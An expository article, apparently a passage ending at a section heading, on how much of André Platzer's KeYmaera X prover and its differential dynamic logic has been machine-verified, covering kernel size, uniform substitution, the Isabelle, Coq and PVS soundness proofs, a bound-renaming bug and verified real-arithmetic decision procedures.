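# How far André Platzer's safety-proving tools have themselves been formally verified

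## What has to be trusted when KeYmaera X reports a proof

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs. It is used to prove safety properties of computer-controlled machines such as cars, trains, aircraft and robots. A user describes the machine's software and physical motion in one mathematical model and states a safety property, for instance that the machine never hits an obstacle. A successful proof covers every situation the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. André Platzer devised the logic behind the prover, differential dynamic logic (dL), and built the prover with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University.

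KeYmaera X came out in April 2015, after two earlier provers for closely related logics, KeYmaera (2007) and KeYmaeraD (2011). *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists its applications, which include obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway control and ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft. An engineer who believes a proof about such a system may drop other precautions, so a wrong proof could do harm. Like other software, the prover can have bugs. Anyone who relies on its results therefore needs to know which parts of it, and of everything around it, could be wrong without anyone noticing.

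### Hybrid programs and the safety formula

A model in KeYmaera X is a hybrid program, which mixes discrete steps, such as assignments, with motion along differential equations. The discrete steps stand for the computer's decisions and the differential equations for the physics. Platzer's language has six constructs:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e at once |
| ?Q | goes on if Q is true, otherwise discards the run |
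| x' = f(x) & Q | follows the differential equation for any length of time, including none, as long as Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, including none |

Several of these leave a choice open (which branch, how long, how many repetitions), so one starting state can lead to many final states, or to none. This is deliberate, because nobody knows exactly when the driver ahead will brake, and a model that leaves the timing open covers every possible moment.

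The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of the program α. A safety claim usually has the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α. The claim is valid if it holds for all real starting values of its variables.

A small example from Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, will serve throughout. A car has position x, velocity v and constant acceleration A:

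A ≥ 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 → [x' = v, v' = A] v ≥ 0

The formula means that if acceleration and velocity start nonnegative, velocity stays nonnegative while position changes at rate v and velocity at rate A. The program may stop following the equations at any time, so a property that holds after every run holds at every moment of the drive. This car has no controller. In *KeYmaera X*, the 2015 paper that introduced the prover, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues add one by putting a choice between accelerating and coasting before the differential equations and repeating the choice and the equations in a loop.

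### Search outside, judgment inside

Finding a proof in dL can take a lot of searching, and the code that searches is large and changes often. KeYmaera X uses a separate, small kernel to determine what counts as proved. The search procedures, which Fulton and colleagues call tactics, only propose steps, and the kernel carries out a step only if its rules allow it. The conjecture and the goals still open are stored in a data structure called the proof object, which only the kernel can create or change. A proof is complete when no open goals remain.

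The kernel is small. *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) reports that it contained 54 axioms and 5 further proof rules written as plain dL formulas, along with general rules for substitution, renaming and elementary logic. One axiom, [a ∪ b]P ↔ [a]P ∧ [b]P, means that P is true after every run of "a or b" exactly when it is true after every run of a and after every run of b. A single rule, uniform substitution, replaces a, b and P with concrete programs and formulas. About 400 tactics are outside the kernel.

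The older KeYmaera worked differently, as its rule for loops shows. To prove that a property survives any number of repetitions, one shows that it holds at the start and that one pass through the loop preserves it. When checking that single pass, the prover must discard most of its assumptions about the starting state, or it could accept a false claim. Suppose x starts at 0, each pass adds 1 to x, and the claim is that x never exceeds 1. If the prover still assumes x = 0 when it checks the single pass, it finds 0 + 1 ≤ 1 and accepts the claim, which fails on the second repetition. Mitsch and Platzer describe how the older prover automatically added surrounding assumptions to rules, so whoever wrote a rule had to foresee and block every harmful case. If a tactic in KeYmaera X makes the same mistake, the kernel rejects the step and the proof fails.

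A recent case shows that such failures do not harm soundness, the property that whatever the rules prove is true. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, this year's comparison of hybrid systems provers, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran KeYmaera X on 141 problems about differential equations. Given hints but no full script, it proved 56, down from 96 the year before, because a change to the command-line interface stopped it from falling back on full automation when a user's tactic failed. The change reduced the number of proofs found but could not have produced a false one.

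How much code is left to trust depends on what one counts. In slides on their 2017 work, *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic (in Isabelle/HOL and Coq)*, Bohrer and colleagues put the older KeYmaera at 66,000 critical lines and the KeYmaera X kernel at 1,700. The exact figures, 65,989 and 1,682, appear in the slides for the 2015 talk on the prover, where Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) warn that such self-reported estimates across different languages and styles deserve a grain of salt. The project's current site, KeYmaera X, gives 2,000 lines for the kernel. Mitsch and Platzer's later count is much less kind to the older prover:

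| What the 2020 count covers | Older KeYmaera | KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|
| Core data structures, rules and reasoning | 105,000 | 2,000 |
| The same plus parsing, printing and the link to arithmetic solvers | 136,000 | 7,000 |
| The whole prover | 182,000 | 64,000 |

The reduction is large by any of these counts. The 7,000 figure is arguably fairer for a user, because an error in translating a question for an outside solver can do as much damage as an error in a rule.

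### One proof, from model to "proved"

Suppose the user types in the car formula and asks for a proof. The prover parses the text, and the kernel creates a proof object with one open goal, the formula itself. A tactic sets the assumptions A ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 aside for later use and turns to the differential equations. These are easy to solve, and the velocity after time t is v + A·t. The tactic then tries to replace the goal about motion with the arithmetic goal that v + A·t ≥ 0 for every t ≥ 0. The older KeYmaera accepted such solutions unchecked from Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, or from a software library. In KeYmaera X, the tactic has to derive the replacement from the axioms, and the kernel checks every step.

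What remains contains no program any more, only real numbers. For this KeYmaera X calls an outside program that performs quantifier elimination: it turns a statement about "all" or "some" real numbers into an equivalent one without those words, which a computer can then evaluate. For the car:

∀t (t ≥ 0 → v + A·t ≥ 0) is equivalent to v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0

Setting t = 0 shows that v must be nonnegative, and A must be too, because a negative A would eventually make the sum negative. The right-hand side is exactly what the user assumed. The outside program reports the goal as true, and the kernel accepts the answer. No open goals remain, so KeYmaera X reports the formula as proved.

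For that report to tell the user something true about a real car, all of the following must hold:

- The model fits the machine.
- The axioms of dL are sound.
- The kernel implements the axioms and rules correctly.
- The outside solver answers arithmetic questions correctly.
- The Scala compiler and runtime, which turn the kernel's source code into a running program, work as they should.

Together these make up the trusted base, everything that must be correct for the proved statement to be true. Users must also trust that the model matches the machine.

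### The model, the code and the compiler

No prover can check by logic alone whether a model fits the machine, and a model's assumptions can be stronger than they look. The 2026 competition report contains a sample model of a car that can accelerate or brake, with the claim that its velocity never becomes negative. The model's differential equations include the condition v ≥ 0, so the program follows them only while velocity is nonnegative, and the claim is true whatever the controller does. The condition is a sensible way to express that brakes stop a car without sending it backwards, but it is an assumption about brakes that the proof does not check. A more extreme case is a model with a test that can never succeed. The test discards every run, so "P is true after every run" holds for any P.

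Missing assumptions are less dangerous because they tend to show up as failed proofs. Platzer's introductory example is a ball released at height H, which is claimed to stay between the ground and H. The first version of the formula is false because it allows the ball to be thrown upwards, so no sound prover will prove it. The user has to add the assumption that the ball starts at rest. False assumptions produce no such warning. For those, KeYmaera X can generate monitors that compare the running machine with its model, according to the Karlsruhe group's KeYmaera X page.

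There is also a small gap between the text a user types and the formula the kernel works on. Fulton and colleagues keep the parser and printer, another 1,700 lines in 2015, from becoming a serious risk by having the program check that the printed form of a formula parses back to the same formula. The program declares the printed formula proved, not the text in the input file, so a careful user would read the printed version.

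The kernel's 2,000 lines of code are few enough for a person to read in full. Reading them matters because ordinary use is bad at exposing the most serious errors. Mitsch and Platzer point out that people quickly notice when something that used to prove no longer does, but nobody notices when the prover becomes able to prove something false. In 2022 the developers changed the kernel so that users could define new functions through differential equations. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) describes the changes as minimal and leaves their formal verification to future work.

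The kernel relies on Scala, the language KeYmaera X is written in, and particularly on Scala's pattern matching, which the code uses to recognise the shape of a formula. Fulton and colleagues compare this to how Isabelle, a widely used general proof assistant, relies on the language Standard ML. The risk seems modest because many other programs use the same compiler every day, but it can change when the compiler does. The developers moved KeYmaera X to Scala 3 for 2026. Its speed and success rates in the competition mostly held up, which is only weak evidence that the new compiler handles the kernel correctly.

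### Why a small kernel does not settle the matter

The kernel applies its axioms without proving them, so if one of the 54 were false for some unusual differential equation, even a kernel with no programming errors would certify false theorems. Rose Bohrer and colleagues stress that making the kernel smaller does not reduce this risk. Because nobody can prove the axioms inside the system that assumes them, Fulton and colleagues kept them few and close to their published form so that people could inspect them. Inspection is more reliable for an axiom like the one about "a or b" than for the axioms about differential equations, whose soundness depends on theorems of real analysis and on long arguments that a reader can get wrong. For this reason, Bohrer and her co-authors set out in 2017 to check the soundness proofs by machine, a project described on her page *KeYmaera X Verification*.

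A proof also depends on the arithmetic solver, which the kernel's line counts leave out. The solver is a large program, and in Mathematica's case outsiders cannot inspect the source code. The 2026 competition report still describes the three available solvers (Z3, Mathematica and its relative Wolfram Engine) as trusted. If any of them wrongly reports that a formula is true, KeYmaera X accepts a false theorem, and nothing in the kernel would catch the error.

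This hardly matters for the toy car, because a reader can do the arithmetic by hand, but it matters more for realistic systems. The 2026 competition included eight larger case studies on train control, flight collision avoidance and robot collision avoidance. KeYmaera X proved five of them without help and all eight when users supplied proof scripts. The three that needed scripts had the more complex arithmetic and spent longer in the outside solver. So KeYmaera X appears to rely more on the solver for the systems where a user would most want assurance.

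KeYmaera X's design limits the risk from solver errors. Arithmetic enters only at the end of each branch of a proof, and KeYmaera X stores each arithmetic fact separately, so a user can check it with a second solver or leave it as an explicit assumption. But a second solver cannot always check the fact. Mitsch and colleagues report that in HHLPy, another hybrid systems prover that uses Z3 and Wolfram Engine, some problems could be solved by only one of the two. A solver with a machine-checked correctness proof would make a second check unnecessary, but the one for KeYmaera X is still under development.

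## Checking that the rules of the logic are sound

The kernel cannot check its own axioms, so someone has to prove them sound outside it. Platzer stated the axioms in a form that keeps their soundness proofs separate and fairly short. Bohrer, Platzer and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg then did most of those proofs in the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Coq (now called Rocq).

### Uniform substitution

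Logicians often state axioms as schemata. A schema is a pattern with blanks that stands for infinitely many formulas, and it may come with conditions on what can fill the blanks. *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Platzer, 2016) gives the example of the older dL axiom for solving a differential equation. The axiom replaces motion along x' = θ with the assignment x := y(t) for every time t ≥ 0. It is sound only if y solves the equation, y starts at the current value of x, and t is a variable not already in use. A prover built on schemata needs code to check such conditions for every schema, and a mistake in any of that code could make the prover accept a false theorem.

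In the newer calculus each axiom is one fixed formula containing placeholder symbols. The axiom for assignment is:

[x := f]p(x) ↔ p(f)

Here f stands for any term and p for any property. The formula means that p is true of x after x takes the value f exactly when p is true of f now. To use the axiom, the kernel replaces f and p everywhere at once. If f becomes x + 1 and p(·) becomes · ≥ 0, where the dot marks p's argument, the result is [x := x + 1] x ≥ 0 ↔ x + 1 ≥ 0. This rule is called uniform substitution, which Platzer adapted from the logician Alonzo Church. In general, it allows inferring σ(φ) from a formula φ, where σ is the list of replacements, provided σ is admissible for φ.

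Proving soundness then requires a single proof that the rule never turns a valid formula into an invalid one, and a proof that each axiom is valid. An axiom is valid if it is true for all values of its variables and all meanings of its placeholder symbols. Because an axiom is a single formula, its proof can ignore how anyone will later use it. The definition of "admissible" contains all the subtle conditions.

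### What the admissibility check prevents

Suppose someone takes the assignment axiom and replaces f with 1 and p(·) with x = 1. The replacement for p ignores its argument and mentions x directly. Careless substitution yields:

[x := 1] x = 1 ↔ x = 1

The left side is always true, since x is 1 after the assignment, but the right side is true only if x was already 1. A prover that accepted this step could derive x = 1 for every x, and from that it could derive any formula.

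The two occurrences of x = 1 refer to x at different times, one after the assignment and one before it. A program binds the variables it can change, and a variable is free in an expression if the expression depends on its value. A substitution is admissible if no replacement brings a free variable into a place where the surrounding program binds it. In the bad step, x is free in the replacement and the assignment binds x, so the kernel rejects the step. Replacing p(·) with · = 1 is admissible and gives [x := 1] x = 1 ↔ 1 = 1, which is correct.

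Clashes are harder to spot when differential equations are involved. An example in Platzer (2019), in *Uniform Substitution At One Fell Swoop*, amounts to this use of the same axiom:

[v := −x][x' = v] x ≥ 0 ↔ [x' = −x] x ≥ 0

Let x start at 1. On the left, v becomes −1 and stays there, so x falls at constant speed and drops below zero after one unit of time. On the right, x falls more slowly as it shrinks and never reaches zero, so the step would equate a false claim with a true one.

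A ban on introducing any new variables would prevent these errors but also block most useful steps. Bohrer and colleagues give the example of the axiom p() → [a]p(), which can soundly be turned into x = 0 → [y' = 1] x = 0. Replacing p() with x = 0 introduces x, which is harmless because y' = 1 changes only y and y'.

### The car, without solving its equations

The earlier proof of the car formula solved its differential equations. dL also allows a proof without solving them, and this approach works for equations whose solutions have no closed form.

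This proof treats v' as a separate variable, called a differential symbol. While a differential equation runs, v' holds the rate at which v changes. At other times, v' can have any value. For a compound term e, the differential (e)' follows from the differential symbols by the usual rules of calculus, so (v²)' equals 2·v·v'. Given A ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, the goal is to prove [x' = v, v' = A] v ≥ 0.

1. Differential induction: if v is nonnegative at the start and its rate of change is never negative during the motion, v stays nonnegative. The first part is an assumption. The second leaves the goal [x' = v, v' = A] (v)' ≥ 0.
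2. Differential effect: at the end of the motion, v' equals the right-hand side of its equation, so an assignment that sets it to that value changes nothing. The goal becomes [x' = v, v' = A][v' := A] (v)' ≥ 0.
3. Gödel's rule: whatever is true in every state is true after every run of any program. It is therefore enough to prove [v' := A] (v)' ≥ 0.
4. The differential of a single variable is its differential symbol, which gives [v' := A] v' ≥ 0.
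5. The assignment axiom reduces this to A ≥ 0. No program can change the constant A, so the original assumption still applies.

Uniform substitution produces the instance needed at each step. The last step also needs a renaming, because the assignment axiom uses the variable x and the goal uses v'. According to the slides by Bohrer and colleagues, the argument takes about 100 steps when written out in full for the proof checker that accompanies the 2017 work.

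### What the 2017 proofs establish

Bohrer wrote the Isabelle version, and Vincent Rahli, Ivana Vukotic and Marcus Völp wrote the Coq version, as she recounts on *KeYmaera X Verification*. Both versions first represent the syntax of dL as data, so that the proof assistant can reason about formulas and programs. They then define the semantics, which is what each construct means. A program's meaning is a set of pairs, each containing a starting state and a state the program can reach from it. For example, the meaning of α ∪ β is the union of the sets for α and β.

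Readers have to trust these definitions, because the proof assistant cannot check that they capture what people mean by a hybrid program. If they failed to, the soundness theorem would still be correct, but it would be about something other than hybrid programs. The semantics is therefore the first thing for a sceptical reader to check. The rules for computing free and bound variables do not need the same trust, because Bohrer and colleagues prove that an expression depends only on its free variables and placeholder symbols, and that a program changes only its bound variables.

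The proof of the substitution theorem uses those two facts. For any admissible substitution, it constructs new meanings for the placeholder symbols so that the original formula is true under the new meanings exactly when the substituted formula is true under the old ones. A valid formula is true under all meanings of its symbols, so if the original formula is valid, the substituted formula is too.

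Most axioms then have short proofs. The Isabelle proof of p() → [a]p() takes one line. Three axioms about differential equations need theorems from real analysis.

Differential induction relies on the mean value theorem. Over any stretch of time, there is some moment when a quantity's rate of change equals its average rate. If a quantity started nonnegative and ended negative, its average rate would be negative, so its rate of change would be negative at some moment, which the axiom's premise rules out.

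**Differential solution** covers equations of the form x' = c with constant c, which x₀ + c·t solves. A claim about every run must hold for every solution, so the proof must show that this solution is the only one. In Isabelle, this follows from the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees exactly one solution near each starting point if the right-hand side varies smoothly enough. Coquelicot, the analysis library used by the Coq team, lacks that theorem, so the team proved uniqueness directly by integrating the constant derivative.

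**Differential ghost** lets a user add an extra variable y, with its own differential equation, to help with a proof. The new equation must be linear in y, because a nonlinear one could make solutions end early. For example, if x' = 1 with x starting at 0, and the added equation is y' = y² + 1, then y goes to infinity before time π wherever it starts. No run of the combined system lasts that long, so x ≤ 4 is true after every run, even though x passes 4 without the ghost. Linearity ensures that y exists for as long as x does, which the Isabelle proof shows using Picard–Lindelöf.

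### Differences and gaps

The two versions made different choices, partly because of the libraries available to them:

| | Isabelle/HOL | Coq |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | finitely many | infinitely many |
| Higher differentials such as x'' | no | yes |
| Functions must have | a continuous first derivative | derivatives of every order |
| Differential ghost, one equation plus the ghost | both directions | one direction |
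| Size in lines | 14,614 | 9,364 of specifications and 16,406 of proofs |

The differential ghost axiom makes a claim about the original system equivalent to a claim about the system with y added. The Coq proof covers only the step from the original system to the larger one, which is easy because every run of the larger system contains a run of the smaller. Users who add a ghost to prove a property need the converse, which requires a solution for y to exist.

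The Coq formalization is closer to KeYmaera X in some other ways. Neither has a fixed limit on the number of variables, so both have to represent infinite sets of them, such as "all variables except x and y". The Coq team built and verified a data structure for these sets. Bohrer didn't need one in the Isabelle formalization because every set of variables there is finite.

Both versions handle systems of differential equations less fully than KeYmaera X does. They prove differential induction for whole systems, but differential ghost only for a single equation plus the ghost, and their differential effect axiom is less flexible than KeYmaera X's. Almost any realistic model has several equations, since position and velocity alone need two. Bohrer and colleagues expected a modest extension to close the gap. They also only partly formalized the rules KeYmaera X uses for ordinary logical connectives,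 and their proof checkers had no built-in support for arithmetic.

Some of this has changed. Bohrer (2025), in *Differential-Dynamic-Logic*, the entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs (a public library of Isabelle proofs), proves differential effect for one equation alongside any others, provided the others do not change the same variable. Well-formed systems already meet that condition, and the two-equation car needs this form. But the lemma is a schema with a side condition, and uniform substitution was meant to remove such schemas. The entry's ghost axiom also still starts from a single equation. The group's more recent development copy, LS-Lab's *Formalization of Differential Dynamic Logic*, supports "a significant fragment" of KeYmaera X's operations, which implies that it does not support all of them. The Coq version seems more out of date, since the instructions in LS-Lab's *Verification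 of KeYmaeraX's core in Coq* require Coq 8.9.1, which was released in 2019.

### The renaming bug

The 2017 work found one real error in KeYmaera X, in bound renaming, an operation that changes which variable an assignment writes to. Given [x := θ]φ, bound renaming produces [y := θ] followed by φ with x and y swapped. The right-hand side θ stays the same because the program evaluates it before assigning the value.

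Swapping x and y in φ also swaps x' and y'. The renaming is therefore sound only if none of y, y' and x' is free in φ. KeYmaera X did not check x'. Bohrer and colleagues call the need for that check counter-intuitive, and a simple example shows why it matters:

[x := x'] x = x'

This is valid, since x takes the value of x' and then equals it. Renaming x to y leaves the x' on the right of the assignment alone but turns the x' in the final claim into y':

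[y := x'] y = y'

Now y takes the value of x', so the claim that y equals y' is false whenever x' and y' differ. A user could have used the error to prove false theorems.

Platzer's paper proofs covered uniform substitution and the axioms but left out renaming, the only part of the kernel without a proof of any kind. It was also the only part in which the team found a bug, which they discovered when they tried to prove that bound renaming was sound. The fix was to add x' to the check. Nothing else had to change, because no existing code in KeYmaera X depended on the faulty behaviour. The soundness lemma in the Archive entry now lists all three variables.

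A single bug is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, machine checking found no false axiom among those it covered, which reflects fairly well on Platzer's paper proofs. The bug also suggests that people reading the code can easily miss an error of this kind, even when there is little code to read.

### Small kernel or verified kernel

Bohrer and colleagues raise the objection that their verification seems to enlarge the trusted base it was meant to secure, since someone who trusts dL because of an Isabelle proof also has to trust Isabelle. Isabelle's core has 8,913 lines, compared with about 1,700 for the KeYmaera X kernel. Coq's kernel has 16,538, and its standalone checker has another 6,720.

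They reply that a small kernel limits programming mistakes, while the formal proofs guard against false axioms. They add that Isabelle and Coq receive a lot of scrutiny, and that a mistake would now have to escape notice in several systems at once. They decline to say whether a small unverified kernel or a larger verified one is easier to get right, because both depend on a good deal of other software. They argue only that the combination is better than either alone.

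The first point is convincing, because an error in Isabelle would matter here only if it allowed a false step in these particular proofs, whereas a false axiom would threaten every KeYmaera X proof that used it. But having two systems gives uneven protection, since the 2017 work proves the harder direction of differential ghost only in Isabelle. Both versions also follow Platzer's published semantics, so a mistake in that definition could easily appear in both.

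Neither version verifies the Scala code that users run. Bohrer and colleagues left a standalone verified kernel to future work. Both of their versions also split substitution into two phases, whereas KeYmaera X uses one, so their theorem is about an equivalent procedure, and users still have to trust that the Scala code matches it.

### Later machine-checked proofs

Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center and the National Institute of Aerospace have since checked the rules independently. In *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024), they prove each dL rule as a lemma in PVS, another proof assistant, where users can then apply it. They prove differential ghost and differential effect for systems of equations, including the direction of differential ghost that the Coq formalization lacks. To do so, they first had to develop the Picard–Lindelöf theorem in PVS.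 Their differential induction rule handles any combination of inequalities joined by "and" or "or", whereas the 2017 versions prove two basic cases and leave the rest to be derived within dL.

The PVS work by Slagel and colleagues, who are outside Platzer's group, is good evidence that the rules for systems are sound. It does not check KeYmaera X's substitution procedure, because it relies on PVS's own mechanism for filling in lemmas and does not prove the uniform substitution rule.

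Platzer has also verified a faster form of substitution. The 2017 procedure checks admissibility again at every operator it passes, repeating a lot of work. The newer one goes through the formula once, collects the variables that have become bound, and checks them only where it makes a replacement. Platzer had considered this idea for dL earlier but dropped it because he lacked a soundness argument. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer 2019) gives a machine-checked Isabelle soundness proof for both the one-pass substitution and the axioms of the game logic, an extension of dL in which two players with opposing goals make the choices.

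The most recent work connects dL to logics for ordinary programming languages. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for combining such logics and proves in Isabelle that the rules are sound. In its case study, a Java controller steers a car towards a stop sign, and dL describes the car's motion. Engineers would otherwise have to rewrite the controller as a hybrid program, which could hide problems such as integer overflow. The Isabelle proof covers only the rules that join the Java and dL parts. Teuber and colleagues verify the parts themselves with existing provers, KeY for Java and KeYmaera X for the motion, so any error in either prover would carry over to the combined result.

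## Checking the real arithmetic

The 2017 proof checkers had no built-in arithmetic, so Bohrer and colleagues gave users two ways to deal with an arithmetic fact. Users could leave it as an open goal, or add it as an axiom and prove it separately in Isabelle or Coq. Either way, the user has to do the work, whereas KeYmaera X leaves it to an outside solver.

### Verify the solver or check its answers

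One way to avoid having to trust the solver is to prove once that its algorithm always answers correctly. Another is to leave the solver unverified but require a certificate with each answer, which is data that a small trusted checker can use to confirm it. For the car's claim that v + A·t ≥ 0, a certificate could record that the left side is the sum of v and the product of A and t, all of which are assumed nonnegative. Other claims need squares, as when x² − 2x + 2 is shown to be always positive by rewriting it as (x − 1)² + 1. Finding such an expression can take a long search, but checking it only requires multiplying it out.

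With certificates, only the checker has to be trusted, so a bug in the solver can leave the user without an answer but cannot produce a false theorem. However, the solver must find a certificate every time, and certificates made of squares only cover claims about all numbers, not claims that some number exists. A verified algorithm needs no certificates, but someone has to verify all of it, and fast algorithms for real arithmetic are long and intricate.

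In 2017 Bohrer and colleagues planned to use certificates, with a solver based on semidefinite programming, a form of numerical optimisation. In its later papers on real arithmetic, Platzer's group verified algorithms instead.

### From a formula to a list of signs

In *A Verified Decision Procedure for Univariate Real Arithmetic with the BKR Algorithm* (2021), Katherine Cordwell (now Kosaian), Tan and Platzer used Isabelle to verify a procedure that Ben-Or, Kozen and Reif (BKR) published in 1986. The proof has about 7,000 lines and covers formulas with one variable. The team chose BKR partly because the fastest known general method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, is so complicated that nobody had fully verified it for several variables.

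Whether the formula x² − 2 = 0 ∧ 3x > 0 is true at a given x depends only on the signs of x² − 2 and 3x. A sign assignment gives each polynomial a sign (positive, negative or zero), and it is consistent if some real x produces it. Seven of the nine possible assignments are consistent here. One of them is (0, +), which x = √2 produces, so the formula is true for some x. Another is (0, −), which x = −√2 produces, so the formula is not true for all x. A complete list of consistent sign assignments is therefore enough to decide whether such a formula is true for some x and whether it is true for all x.

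Nobody can try every real number, but a polynomial can change sign only by passing through zero. Its sign is constant between neighbouring roots, so it is enough to look at the roots themselves and at one sample point in each gap. The procedure gets there as follows:

1. It factors the polynomials so that no two factors share a root. Here the factors are x² − 2 and x.
2. It finds the signs of the other factors at the roots of each factor. This gives every assignment that contains a zero.
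3. It builds a new polynomial p whose roots are the sample points. To do this it multiplies the factors together, takes the derivative, and multiplies that by (x − k)(x + k), where k is larger in size than any root.
4. It finds the signs of all the factors at the roots of p.

Step 3 works because a polynomial's derivative has a root between any two of the polynomial's roots (Rolle's theorem), and −k and k lie beyond the outermost roots. In the example, the product is x³ − 2x and its derivative is 3x² − 2. With k = 2, the sample points are −2, 2 and roughly ±0.82, one in each of the four intervals separated by the roots −√2, 0 and √2.

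### Counting roots without finding them

Steps 2 and 4 both ask for the signs of some polynomials at the roots of another. Roots are often irrational and expensive to represent exactly, so BKR avoids computing them. It uses the Tarski query, which for polynomials p and q is

N(p, q) = (number of real roots of p where q > 0) − (number of real roots of p where q < 0)

Repeated division is enough to compute this number. The sequence starts with p and p′·q, where p′ is the derivative of p. Each later polynomial is the remainder from dividing the second-to-last polynomial by the last, with its sign reversed. For p = x³ − x and q = 1, the sequence is x³ − x, 3x² − 1, (2/3)x, 1. The leading coefficients 1, 3, 2/3, 1 never change sign. Reversing the signs of the coefficients of odd powers gives −1, 3, −2/3, 1, which changes sign three times. The query is the second count minus the first, so N(p,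 1) = 3 − 0 = 3, which matches the three real roots of p. The general result is the Sturm–Tarski theorem, which Wenda Li had already proved in Isabelle.

Cordwell and colleagues use the same p to illustrate the whole method, with q₁ = 3x³ + 2 and q₂ = 2x² − 1. Let a, b, c and d be the numbers of roots of p at which the signs of q₁ and q₂ are (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−). Four Tarski queries give four equations:

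| Query | Equation |
|---|---|
| N(p, 1) = 3 | a + b + c + d = 3 |
| N(p, q₁) = 1 | a + b − c − d = 1 |
| N(p, q₂) = 1 | a − b + c − d = 1 |
| N(p, q₁·q₂) = −1 | a − b − c + d = −1 |

The only solution is a = b = c = 1 and d = 0, so every sign assignment except (−,−) is consistent. Evaluating q₁ and q₂ at the roots of p, which are −1, 0 and 1, confirms this by giving (−,+), (+,−) and (+,+).

In matrix form the equations are M·w = v, where M contains the coefficients 1 and −1, w the unknown counts and v the queries. This method goes back to Tarski, but it needs 2ⁿ queries for n polynomials. BKR instead builds the system in stages and discards what it can at each one.

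In the base case, two queries for q₁ alone show that it is positive at two roots and negative at one. The result for q₂ is the same.

The combination step pairs each sign of q₁ with each sign of q₂, which produces the four-equation system above. The new matrix is the Kronecker product of the two smaller ones, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies a full copy of the other. If both small matrices are invertible, so is the product, and the system has exactly one solution.

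Because d = 0, the reduction step deletes the column for (−,−). Without d, the last equation is the second plus the third minus the first, so the procedure drops it and its query, leaving three equations in three unknowns.

In this example, BKR's stages take 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 queries, while the naive method takes 4. BKR needs fewer queries than the naive method on longer lists, because the number of assignments left after a reduction can never exceed the number of roots of p. With ten polynomials and this p, the naive method would need 1,024 queries, while BKR would never carry more than three assignments from one stage to the next.

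The main theorem is that the procedure answers "true" exactly when the formula holds for all real x, or for some real x, depending on the question. Cordwell and colleagues prove it by showing that at every stage the list of candidates includes all the consistent assignments and the matrix is invertible. They found the reduction step the hardest because deleting rows and columns could easily destroy invertibility, and it required new proofs about matrix rank.

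### How fast the verified procedure runs

The team exported the procedure from Isabelle to the programming language Standard ML and ran it on ten problems from earlier work by Li, Passmore and Paulson. They compared it with an unverified program that uses the naive method, and with Li, Passmore and Paulson's own Isabelle tactic, which gets certificates from Mathematica and checks them in Isabelle. These are six of the ten, with times in seconds and a limit of one hour:

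| Problem | Factors (highest degree) | Queries, naive | Queries, BKR | Time, naive | Time, BKR | Time, certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ex1 | 3 (1) | 20 | 31 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 3.0 |
| ex1∧2 | 9 (1) | 2,816 | 298 | 317 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ex1∧2∧5 | 14 (3) | 131,072 | 826 | timeout | 437 | 3.7 |
| ex3 | 5 (22) | 112 | 120 | 1,795 | 1,865 | 3.6 |
| ex6 | 22 (8) | 50,331,648 | unfinished | timeout | timeout | 6.2 |
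| ex7 | 10 (11) | 6,144 | unfinished | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The reduction step cuts the time on ex1∧2, which joins two of the other problems, by a factor of about 100. It does not speed up ex3, which has few factors but very high degrees, so each query is slow. On ex6 and ex7, the verified code ran out of time before finishing one query.

The cause is the size of the numbers. A query multiplies several polynomials together, so their degrees add up and the sequence of divisions gets longer. Each division by a leading coefficient can create fractions, and the next division combines those into longer fractions. In the Isabelle version, the number of digits can grow exponentially. Known remedies include pseudo-division, which multiplies through first so that no fractions arise. An older verified procedure in PVS already uses pseudo-division, but Cordwell and colleagues left it for later.

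On this evidence, certificates are the more practical choice for problems with one variable. The tactic solved nine problems out of ten, each in at most seven seconds, including about three to start Mathematica. It still needs Mathematica to run, but its proofs do not depend on Mathematica's answers being correct.

### Several variables

A one-variable procedure is of little use to KeYmaera X. Even the toy car has three variables in its arithmetic: v, A and t.

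*A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Tan and Platzer, 2022) extended the method to any number of variables. The algorithm treats each polynomial as a polynomial in one variable whose coefficients contain the other variables. The Tarski query depends only on the signs of leading coefficients, so the algorithm can branch on each combination of signs without knowing the coefficients' values.

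For example, let p = y²x + 1 and q = yx + 1, treated as polynomials in x. If y is not zero, the leading coefficients in the division sequence are y², y³ and y − 1. In the branch where y² and y³ are positive and y − 1 is negative, the query is −1. This is correct because the only root of p is x = −1/y², where q equals 1 − 1/y, which is negative for y between 0 and 1.

To eliminate "for all x", the procedure keeps the branches in which every sign assignment makes the formula true and joins their assumptions with "or". The result no longer contains x. The procedure then moves outwards to the next quantifier.

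The formalization, about 8,500 lines long, proves that the output contains no quantifiers and is equivalent to the input for all values of the remaining variables. No earlier procedure in Isabelle had both guarantees for real arithmetic. Cohen and Mahboubi had already verified Tarski's original algorithm in Coq, but its running time grows so fast that they regarded the result as mainly theoretical.

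Kosaian and colleagues also report that, without help from other methods, their code appears to hang on all but the simplest one-variable problems. They suspect that excessive branching is part of the cause. The procedure considers impossible cases, such as y² < 0, and even branches on the signs of constants. The original BKR method would follow only consistent branches, but it is more deeply recursive and so harder to verify. John Canny later found a mistake in the original estimate of its running time for several variables.

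### Virtual substitution

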